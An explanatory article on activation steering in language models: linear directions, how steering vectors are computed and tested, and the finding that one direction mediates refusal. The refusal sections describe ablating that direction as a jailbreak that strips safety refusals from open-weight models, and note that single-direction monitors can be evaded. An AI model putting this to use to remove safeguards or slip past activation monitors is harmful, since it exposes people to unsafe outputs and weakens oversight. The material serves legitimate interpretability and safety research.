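# When a single direction in a language model's activations controls a broad behaviour

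## Activations, directions and the claim that one direction controls a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter. Several research groups have reported that altering the activations in one fixed way changes a whole behaviour. For example, a chat model stops refusing harmful requests or drifts out of its role as an assistant. Geometrically, the change moves the activations along a single direction. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, investigate whether one direction really controls such a behaviour, and for which behaviours this is true. Most of the measurements come from models with published weights and roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters,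 so they may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### From tokens to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of several units that work in parallel and go by the name of heads, brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector on its own, through a bank of units known as neurons. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

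- after attention: y = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)
- after the MLP: new x = y + MLP(y)

After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream's value for one token at one layer is an activation, a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An experimenter who adds a vector at some layer therefore does much the same thing as a layer, and later layers process the sum like any other activation.

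Developers build chat models in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a large amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and usually declines harmful requests. A chat model receives each message inside a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's text ends and the reply begins. Researchers often measure activations at these tokens, just before the model starts its reply.

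### Directions, projections and subspaces

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. The projection of an activation x onto a direction r is a number, the dot product r·x, which measures how far x extends along r.

In a two-dimensional example with x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of x onto r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding 3r to x gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5. Subtracting 2r from x gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the projection to zero and leaves the component perpendicular to r unchanged.

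Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the x and r above, it is about 0.89. Two random directions in high dimensions have a cosine similarity very close to zero, typically about ±0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, so a value of 0.3 between two independently estimated directions is far above chance.

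A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. One direction spans a line, and two independent directions span a plane.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three meanings of it in the literature. The first is that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, can predict whether the concept is present. The third is that adding a suitable vector can change the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

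They proved that the three are connected under certain assumptions, and tested them on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, including verb tense, grammatical number and translation between languages, the differences between word pairs lined up far better than differences between random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female direction did not. When they added the male-to-female vector to the model's state after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

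These results concern single words and the last layer. Refusal and flattery have no neat list of word pairs, and most steering experiments intervene in the middle of the network, where the proofs do not apply. Park and colleagues also showed that training does not fix the angles between concept directions in the last layer, because stretching the space of output words and compensating in the space of contexts gives exactly the same predictions with different cosines. Researchers mostly use ordinary Euclidean cosines anyway, which is a reasonable convention.

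The hypothesis is false as a claim about everything a network represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weaker claim that *some* features are directions is almost impossible to refute, so the survey recommends naming the model, layer, property and data in each claim. The choice of property made a large difference in a small network that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the property was whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

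Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a linear function of the activation predicts the property to within some stated error. The second is that the model uses this information, so that changing the activation along the direction produces the matching change in output. There can be evidence for one without the other. If French text in a dataset is mostly about men, a probe for French may partly detect text about men, and that component may have no effect on which language the model writes in. In the opposite case, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with methods that learn a direction as part of training. The learned directions changed behaviour effectively but detected the concept only slightly better than random directions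 did.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably tracks far more properties of text than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used very small networks to show how this could work. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

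Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. The interference can be small in high dimensions, where the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that exponentially many features can fit even if a linear reader must be able to recover each one.

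*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which one number, h, stores two on/off features as the first minus the second. A positive h means only the first is on, and a negative h means only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then zero, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently 5% of the time, a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 95% of the variance of each. The best linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear probe does not prove that the information is missing.

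Overlap also makes the best direction for reading a feature differ from the direction for writing it. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises A alone, but a probe that uses (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 for every unit of B. To measure A alone, the probe must use (1, −0.75). More generally, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors have the same number of entries but transform by different rules when the coordinates change, so one is not guaranteed to work as the other. Estimation adds further error because, as Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) note in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, a direction computed from a finite set of examples can absorb other features that happen to occur alongside the intended one.

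A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations, without labels, to separate superposed features. It learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of them, with nearly all the weights pushed to zero. Each entry in the collection, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a weight that varies from token to token. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its weight, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. Latents are not necessarily the model's true components, however. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE can split one feature into several latents, and SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values have scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

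### Few directions or few parts

A behaviour can be simple in two unrelated ways. It is low-dimensional if only a few directions in activation space matter for it, and sparse if only a few neurons, attention heads or SAE latents matter.

Low dimensionality and sparsity are independent properties. A single direction can have a nonzero entry in all 4,096 of its positions, which makes it one-dimensional but not sparse. Conversely, twenty neurons out of a hundred thousand are a sparse set, but they span twenty dimensions if they write to the residual stream along linearly independent directions. Shi and colleagues illustrate the independence by starting with two features on two separate neurons and rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still two perpendicular directions and no information is lost.

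The number of nonzero entries in a residual-stream direction means little, because rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would change the entries without changing the model's behaviour. Sparsity is more useful for describing components such as neurons and heads, or the latents of a trained SAE. Evidence that one direction controls refusal therefore does not show how many components write to that direction, and a handful of important heads could use one direction or several.

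### What it means for one direction to mediate a behaviour

Researchers were doing arithmetic on language models' internal vectors before chat models existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors of a small language model supported sums such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Such results proved fragile, and one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger one. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) applied the same subtraction to the activations of a running model. The researchers ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer, and added the difference while the model continued some other text. This shifted the continuation towards affection. At the best layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL,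 adding a vector for weddings raised the share of outputs containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) developed this into a broader research programme, drawing on the school of neuroscience that studies activity across whole populations of neurons. It used directions both to read and to control properties that matter for safety, including honesty and power-seeking. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) then made the strong form of the claim in its title.

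Spelled out, the claim is that a direction r mediates a behaviour, in a given model and on a given set of prompts, if:

1. adding r to the activations (x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength) produces the behaviour on prompts where it would otherwise be absent;
2. removing r from the activations (x′ = x − (r·x)r) suppresses the behaviour on prompts where it would otherwise appear;
3. little else about the model's output changes.

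*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) says that adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient, and removing it gives evidence on whether it is necessary. It treats one direction as the simplest case of the more general question of how many directions, k, an experimenter must add or remove to control the behaviour.

The third condition, that little else changes, is easy to neglect but important, because a large enough disturbance will stop a model from refusing by stopping it from writing sentences. Milder damage is also common. When Turner and colleagues steered the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but their measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Whether that rise counts as changing "little else" depends on the threshold one chooses.

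Removing r depends only on the line along which it lies, while adding it also requires a sign and a strength. Both operations are legitimate, but "one direction" therefore means slightly different things in each. Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi's team added their vector at its original length but scaled it to length one before removing it, and reported both results as evidence for a single direction.

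Showing that a direction mediates a behaviour is stronger evidence than showing that a probe works, but weaker than an explanation. Shi and colleagues propose a scale for claims about features, on which intervening on a feature and observing a change in behaviour is one level below the top. The top level requires an account that also predicts the results of experiments it was not built to fit. A direction can pass all three tests above without anyone knowing how the model computes and uses it, and the definition allows other directions to pass too.

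If a single direction mediated a behaviour, developers could monitor the behaviour with one dot product per token, provided that the activation along that direction also measures it. This takes little enough compute to run on everything a model reads or writes. Developers could also correct an unwanted trait with a single vector, without retraining. Anyone who holds the weights could remove a safeguard just as easily, as Arditi and colleagues showed when they used their refusal direction as a jailbreak. These uses all depend on there being only one direction. If a behaviour can run along five independent directions, a monitor on one of them can miss the behaviour when it runs along the other four, and removing that one may leave the behaviour intact.

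## How a behaviour direction is found and tested

To find a direction for a behaviour, researchers collect text that shows the behaviour and comparable text that does not. They run the model on both and record its activations at a chosen layer and token position. They compute one or more candidate directions from these activations and use held-out data to choose among them. To test the chosen direction, they add it to the activations or remove it from them while the model runs, then score the model's output. The researchers' choices at each step can change the result.

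### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, the method that most later work follows. Many papers credit it to Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) because the conference version gives the first author's name as Nina Rimsky.

Turner and colleagues had subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another, and the outcome depended heavily on the two prompts. CAA averages over hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. One question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The letter for "yes" completes the positive text and the letter for "no" the negative one. The researchers recorded the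 activation at the letter and averaged the differences over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

Both sides of a pair contain the same question, so its topic and wording cancel out. The answer letter differs within a pair and does not cancel, so if the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would mostly encode the difference between A and B. The researchers therefore plotted the activations in two dimensions to see whether they separated by behaviour as well as by letter. For refusal questions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the separation by behaviour appeared abruptly at layer 10.

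They then tried each vector at every layer on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

A change in letter probabilities does not guarantee a change in what the model writes. The refusal vector moved the larger model's probability of the refusing answer between 0.56 and 0.86. But when GPT-4 rated the smaller model's free-text answers for refusal, the average score stayed between 4.60 and 4.62 whether the researchers added the vector, subtracted it or didn't use it.

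### Building the contrast and recording activations

Any average difference between the two sets of text ends up in the vector, whether or not it has anything to do with the behaviour. The main defence is to match the two sets closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of instructions that differed only in a closing sentence, which told the model either to report a past mistake truthfully or to deflect. Arditi and colleagues used a looser contrast for refusal, comparing 128 harmful instructions from safety datasets with 128 harmless ones from a general collection. The two lists differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses, and the researchers acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

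A language model does not always behave as instructed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,200 responses for each character they wanted a model to play, then used a second model to discard the responses in which the first had not taken on the role.

Researchers also have to choose whether the negative set contains the opposite of the behaviour or ordinary text. The direction found by subtracting casual text from formal text may differ from the one found by subtracting ordinary text.

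The type of contrast usually determines the token position where the activation is read. CAA reads it at the answer letter. Arditi's team read it at the template tokens after the user's instruction, while Herbster's and Lu's teams averaged it over all the tokens of the response. To find where steering works best, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four places within each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Steering worked best in the residual stream, where it improved up to the middle layers and then declined. A plausible reason is that early layers have not yet computed an abstract property such as corrigibility, while late layers have already used it.

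Finding a direction that steers a behaviour does not show that it is the only one. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built CAA vectors from seven prompt formats and tested the method on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Different formats gave vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well overall.

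### Four ways to compute a direction

Formal tone makes a convenient harmless example. Suppose that activations have only three dimensions, that the average activation on formal text is (4, 2, 0), and that the average on casual text is (1, −2, 0). The difference in means is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (4, 2, 0) − (1, −2, 0) = (3, 4, 0)

Its length is 5, so the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). With paired examples, this is the same as the CAA formula.

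Im and Li proved that, of all fixed vectors, adding the difference in means brings negative activations closest to their positive partners, as measured by average squared distance. This follows because an average always minimises squared distance, and the proof does not cover what the model does with the shifted activation. The difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, and outliers can distort it. It also misses differences that do not affect the average, such as how widely each class's activations spread, as Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*.

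A logistic probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that an activation x comes from formal text:

P(formal | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, and the direction is w divided by its length. The probe is biased towards whatever separates the classes most cleanly. When the behaviour overlaps with other features that are equally common in both sets, the probe tends towards the direction for detecting the behaviour, while the difference in means gives the direction for producing it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) likewise reports that, for true and false statements, directions from a difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic probes but had more influence on the model's outputs. According to Pham and colleagues, when activations within each class scatter equally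 in all directions, the difference in means is also the best separating direction by the criterion of Fisher's linear discriminant.

Another weakness of probes is that their training accuracy is almost no help in deciding which direction to use. A probe can almost always split a hundred activations perfectly in a space of thousands of dimensions, even when the labels are random, and many different weight vectors will do it. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a truth probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 kept a training accuracy between 0.98 and 1.00 whether the researchers penalised large weights strongly or not at all.

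Principal component analysis (PCA) can take the paired differences dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ and find the unit vector u along which they vary most:

u maximises Σ (u·(dᵢ − d̄))²

Here d̄ is the average difference, the same vector that difference in means gives. Standard PCA subtracts it before looking for variation. If every formal text differed from its casual partner by exactly (3, 4, 0), nothing would remain after the subtraction, and PCA would find no direction. With real data, PCA favours the ways the differences vary from pair to pair, which may have little to do with tone. Im and Li found this in their corrigibility data, where the positive and negative activations differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector.

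*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version of PCA that centres each pair on its own midpoint. This keeps the average difference in the calculation, so a shift that all pairs share can dominate the result. PCA does not determine the sign of the direction, since a direction u and its opposite −u fit equally well, so *EasySteer* chooses the sign by checking which end the positive examples project onto. Another variant, in the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025), pools all the activations and ignores the labels. It can find the behaviour only if the behaviour is the largest source of variation in the data.

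The last method skips the comparison of activations and optimises the vector directly. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts v to make chosen outputs yᵢ more likely after prompts pᵢ:

v minimises −Σ log P(yᵢ | pᵢ, with v added to the activations)

Im and Li trace this approach to a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues. A 2024 variant by Yuanpu Cao and colleagues also makes an opposite answer less likely. Optimisation favours any direction that produces the target text, including directions that work through mechanisms the model never uses on its own. That may be why the directions that Hsu and colleagues learned steered the model well but detected the corresponding concepts poorly. Researchers have also used optimisation to look for refusal directions other than the one given by the difference in means.

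Im and Li compared all of these except direct optimisation on seven behaviours in the same Llama model. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 86% with the difference in means, 79% with a classifier and 64% with either form of PCA. The difference in means scored highest on all seven behaviours in multiple choice, but the classifier did better on three of them in free text. The classifier's lower multiple-choice scores may be partly due to the length of its vector, which pointed in a similar direction but was much shorter, and the researchers multiplied it by 3 at most. Herbster and colleagues also found that their logistic directions lay close to the difference in means at every layer. The difference in means is a sensible default, mainly because it takes little compute and has nothing to tune. The evidence against PCA on paired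 differences is stronger than the evidence against classifiers.

### Choosing among candidates

Computing a vector for each layer and several token positions gives a hundred or more candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among theirs using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions. Generating full answers for every candidate would have taken too long, so they looked only at the first token of the reply. Each model starts its refusals with a few characteristic phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so they estimated whether it would refuse from the combined probability of those phrases' first tokens.

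They computed three scores for each candidate:

- how likely the model is to refuse harmful instructions after ablation of the candidate;
- how likely it is to refuse harmless instructions after addition of the candidate;
- how much ablation changes the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

The team chose the candidate with the lowest score on the first measure, provided that adding it made refusal more likely than not and that the divergence stayed below 0.1. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction there might only block the word "I". That would prevent the usual refusal phrases without affecting whatever led the model to refuse.

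The selected layers ranged from about a quarter of the way through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to more than three quarters of the way through the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Some candidates also passed by wider margins than others. On a log-odds scale where zero means even odds, the score for inducing refusal was 0.13 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

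The best of a hundred candidate directions will look good on the prompts used to select it, partly by luck, so the final test needs new prompts. Arditi's team kept the training, validation and test instructions separate. They describe their result as an existence proof, and say their extraction method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal.

### Adding, ablating and capping

Besides addition and ablation, a third basic intervention is capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced. It raises an activation's projection on r to t if the projection is below t, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Despite its name, this form of capping sets a floor. The table shows the results of applying all three interventions to a formal activation, (4, 2, 7), and a casual one, (1, −2, 3). The third coordinate stands for everything unrelated to tone. The last row shows a corrected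 form of ablation that uses the casual mean μ⁻.

| Intervention | Formula | Formal (4, 2, 7) becomes | Casual (1, −2, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 5 | x + αr | (7, 6, 7) | (4, 2, 3) |
| Ablation | x − (r·x)r | (1.6, −1.2, 7) | (1.6, −1.2, 3) |
| Capping, t = 2 | x + max(t − r·x, 0)r | (4, 2, 7) | (2.8, 0.4, 3) |
| Affine ablation | x − (r·x)r + (r·μ⁻)r | (1, −2, 7) | (1, −2, 3) |

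None of the interventions changes the third coordinate. Adding 5r, the whole difference vector, raises the casual activation's projection from −1 to 4, making it a typical formal activation. It also raises the formal activation's projection from 4 to 9, far beyond anything in the formal examples. This overshoot can do harm in practice. On questions where the model already favoured the target answer, Im and Li found that adding the difference in means lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points.

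Ablation sets both projections to zero. Casual text has an average projection of −1, so zero lies a fifth of the way from the casual mean to the formal mean, and ablating the "formality direction" makes a casual activation slightly more formal. Zero has no special meaning here, and Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that this is normal, because typical activations lie far from the origin and the usual level of most behaviours is not "none".

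They fix this by resetting the projection to its average on examples without the behaviour, as in the last row of the table. This operation is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Adding α(μ⁺ − μ⁻) afterwards sets the projection to the casual mean when α is 0 and the formal mean when α is 1, whatever its original value.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine method on refusal in ten models. The clearest case was a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which produced strings of digits and word fragments under ordinary ablation but coherent text under the affine version. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the affine method made the refusal rate depend much less on the prompt than plain addition did. However, harmful and harmless prompts gave nearly the same result only at settings of about −0.5 and 1.5, rather than the intended 0 and 1. Ordinary ablation had worked on the transformers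 that Arditi's team studied, so the correction matters more for some models than for others. It takes almost no extra computation, because computing a difference in means already produces the reference mean.

Researchers also have to decide where to intervene. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated the direction at every layer and token, after both attention and the MLP. Had they ablated it at only one layer, later layers could have written it back. Lu and colleagues found that capping needed several adjacent layers, and chose 8 of the 64 layers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 of the 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. To set the floor, they collected projections from many responses, both in the model's normal character and in other roles, and compared four percentiles as possible floors. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving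 the model's abilities.

Herbster and colleagues developed two other methods that change only the tokens on the wrong side of a logistic probe's decision boundary. One moves all of these tokens to the same target projection. The other reflects them across the boundary, so tokens farther from it move farther. In the example, if the boundary lay halfway between the means, at 1.5, a full reflection would take a projection of −1 to 4. In tests on two models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, both methods preserved general abilities better than uniform addition did.

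### Steering strength

Papers scale the multiplier α differently, so the same value may push activations much harder in one paper than in another. In the example, α = 1 moves the projection by 5 if it multiplies the raw difference vector and by 1 if it multiplies the unit direction. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to the same length for all behaviours. Lu's team measured strength relative to the average length of an activation at the chosen layer, and Herbster's team measured it relative to the distance between the two class means.

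The same problem arises between layers. Activations grow longer as they pass through the network, so a vector of fixed length has relatively less effect in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier when they compared layers, and note that this may have skewed their choice of the best layer.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model, in which a concept is a set of words, to predict what happens as the steering strength α increases, and compares the predictions with eleven real language models. The probability of the target concept should rise along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words instead rises, peaks and then falls, and words outside the concept peak earlier than words inside it. This suggests a useful middle range of α, where the concept is prominent but probability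 is not yet concentrated on a few words.

For small α, the push worsens general performance only slightly, because training has already brought the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy) to a minimum, and near a minimum a small step in any direction raises the error very little. The increase is proportional to α², so doubling a weak push roughly quadruples it.

When α is very large, the output stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so a large enough αv outweighs everything else, and the rest of the model receives essentially the same input whatever the user wrote. With a "joy" vector at α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

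The results from real models mostly matched the theory. On a million tokens of web text, the error was lowest at α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. The concept probability curves were mostly S-shaped, except in some cases where the model began to produce strings of punctuation.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength at which the model still works, then searching below it for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. Herbster and colleagues applied much the same rule, choosing the layer, strength and token positions that gave the highest trait score while coherence stayed at 90% or more of its normal level. The 90% threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would tend to select weaker steering.

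### Scoring and controls

Keyword matching is the easiest way to score outputs, but it sometimes wrongly counts an answer as compliance or as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one ablated model produced an offer to help followed by an explanation of why the Earth is round, which counted as compliance. Another model's output opened with a standard refusal but went on to give harmful instructions, which counted as a refusal. The team therefore added a second score from a model that classifies content as harmful or not. Panickssery and colleagues warn that ratings from a model judge, in their case GPT-4, can also shift with the wording of the scoring prompt, and they checked a sample by hand.

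Even with good scores, a sound study needs several controls:

- random directions of the same size as the steering vector;
- a measure of coherence;
- benchmarks unrelated to the behaviour;
- prompts on topics that played no part in finding the direction;
- tests of both addition and ablation.

Testing random directions shows how much of an effect comes from merely disturbing the model. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a random vector scaled to the length of the CAA vector. This is a good control for addition but a weak one for ablation, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any activation and removing it changes very little. A fairer comparison would remove another direction on which activations have large projections.

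Coherence scores can miss damage that builds up slowly. When Herbster and colleagues extended their tests to multi-turn conversations, uniform addition led to heavy repetition within and between replies. Their two selective methods caused much less.

A small drop in a benchmark score can be a large share of a model's margin over chance. Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did not significantly affect general knowledge. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct one of two answers, which was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would give 0.5, so in the worst case steering removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Lu and colleagues used a broader set of benchmarks, with separate tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included the last because they suspected that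 their intervention might weaken "soft skills" in particular.

Some benchmarks that seem unrelated to a behaviour overlap with it. After Arditi's team removed the refusal direction, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss.

Testing a direction on held-out topics helps detect whether it tracks the subject of the training examples instead of the behaviour. If all the formal training texts were legal letters and all the casual ones were about football, the "formality" direction might work on more letters and football chat but fail on recipes. Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty direction in quite different settings, including a multiplayer game of deception.

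Addition and ablation catch different mistakes. A direction that makes a model write formally when added may only raise the probability of a few formal words, in which case ablating it would leave most of the model's own formality in place. Ablation may also suppress formal writing by damaging something else that it depends on. Adding the direction would then probably not make casual text formal.

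## Refusal of harmful requests

Much of the interest in single directions comes from a result about refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they selected one difference-in-means vector from candidates at different layers and template positions.

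### One direction in 13 models

The researchers first ablated the direction while each model responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but with the direction removed they mostly complied, and a separate safety classifier classified many of the answers as unsafe. The researchers then added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Both effects appeared in all five model families, so they are unlikely to come from one developer's training method.

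Removing the direction had small side effects. 11 of the 13 models stayed within the margin of error of their original scores on tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic word problems. The exceptions were the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 34-billion-parameter Yi. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points.

This is a strong result by the three conditions for mediation. It also shows that refusal training in open-weight models is fragile. It does not rule out other directions that would pass the same tests, and later work has found some.

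The experiment also does not show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the two sets of training instructions differed in both. A model would stop refusing if it lost either the signal that a request is harmful or the signal to decline.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two signals apart in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Using chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template that follows it, immediately before the reply. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole instruction, yet the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the template tokens. Something relevant to refusal therefore seemed to happen between the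 two positions.

The researchers then examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They measured whether the activations for these cases were closer to those of refused harmful requests or to those of accepted harmless ones. The activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model went on to refuse at the end of the template.

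This suggests that the models represent harmfulness first and refusal slightly later. But the models may instead have misclassified the unusual requests by the second position, in which case both positions would encode harmfulness. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

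Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question after the instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly", which often opens a helpful reply, if it could, and "No", which sounds like a refusal, if it could not.

For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

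The last result is the most informative, because if the refusal direction encoded harmfulness, adding it to a harmful request should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The cake example is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" that the model still judged the cake to be harmless, but the refusal direction favours words such as "No" whatever the model's assessment. The test shows that the two directions do different things, but not that refusal steering leaves the assessment of harm intact.

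The separation helps explain how a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. On some jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusal training, the activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for harmful requests, but the refusal signal was suppressed. The team built a detector that classifies requests by their activation at that position. On harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and introduces a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

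The two positions matter because an ordinary chat model has to begin either a refusal or an answer with its first token, whereas a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that fixing the chain of thought in four open reasoning models greatly reduced the variation in whether a model refused. In distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. A direction measured at the end of the prompt may therefore miss much of what determines refusal in reasoning models.

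### A persona direction that blocks refusal

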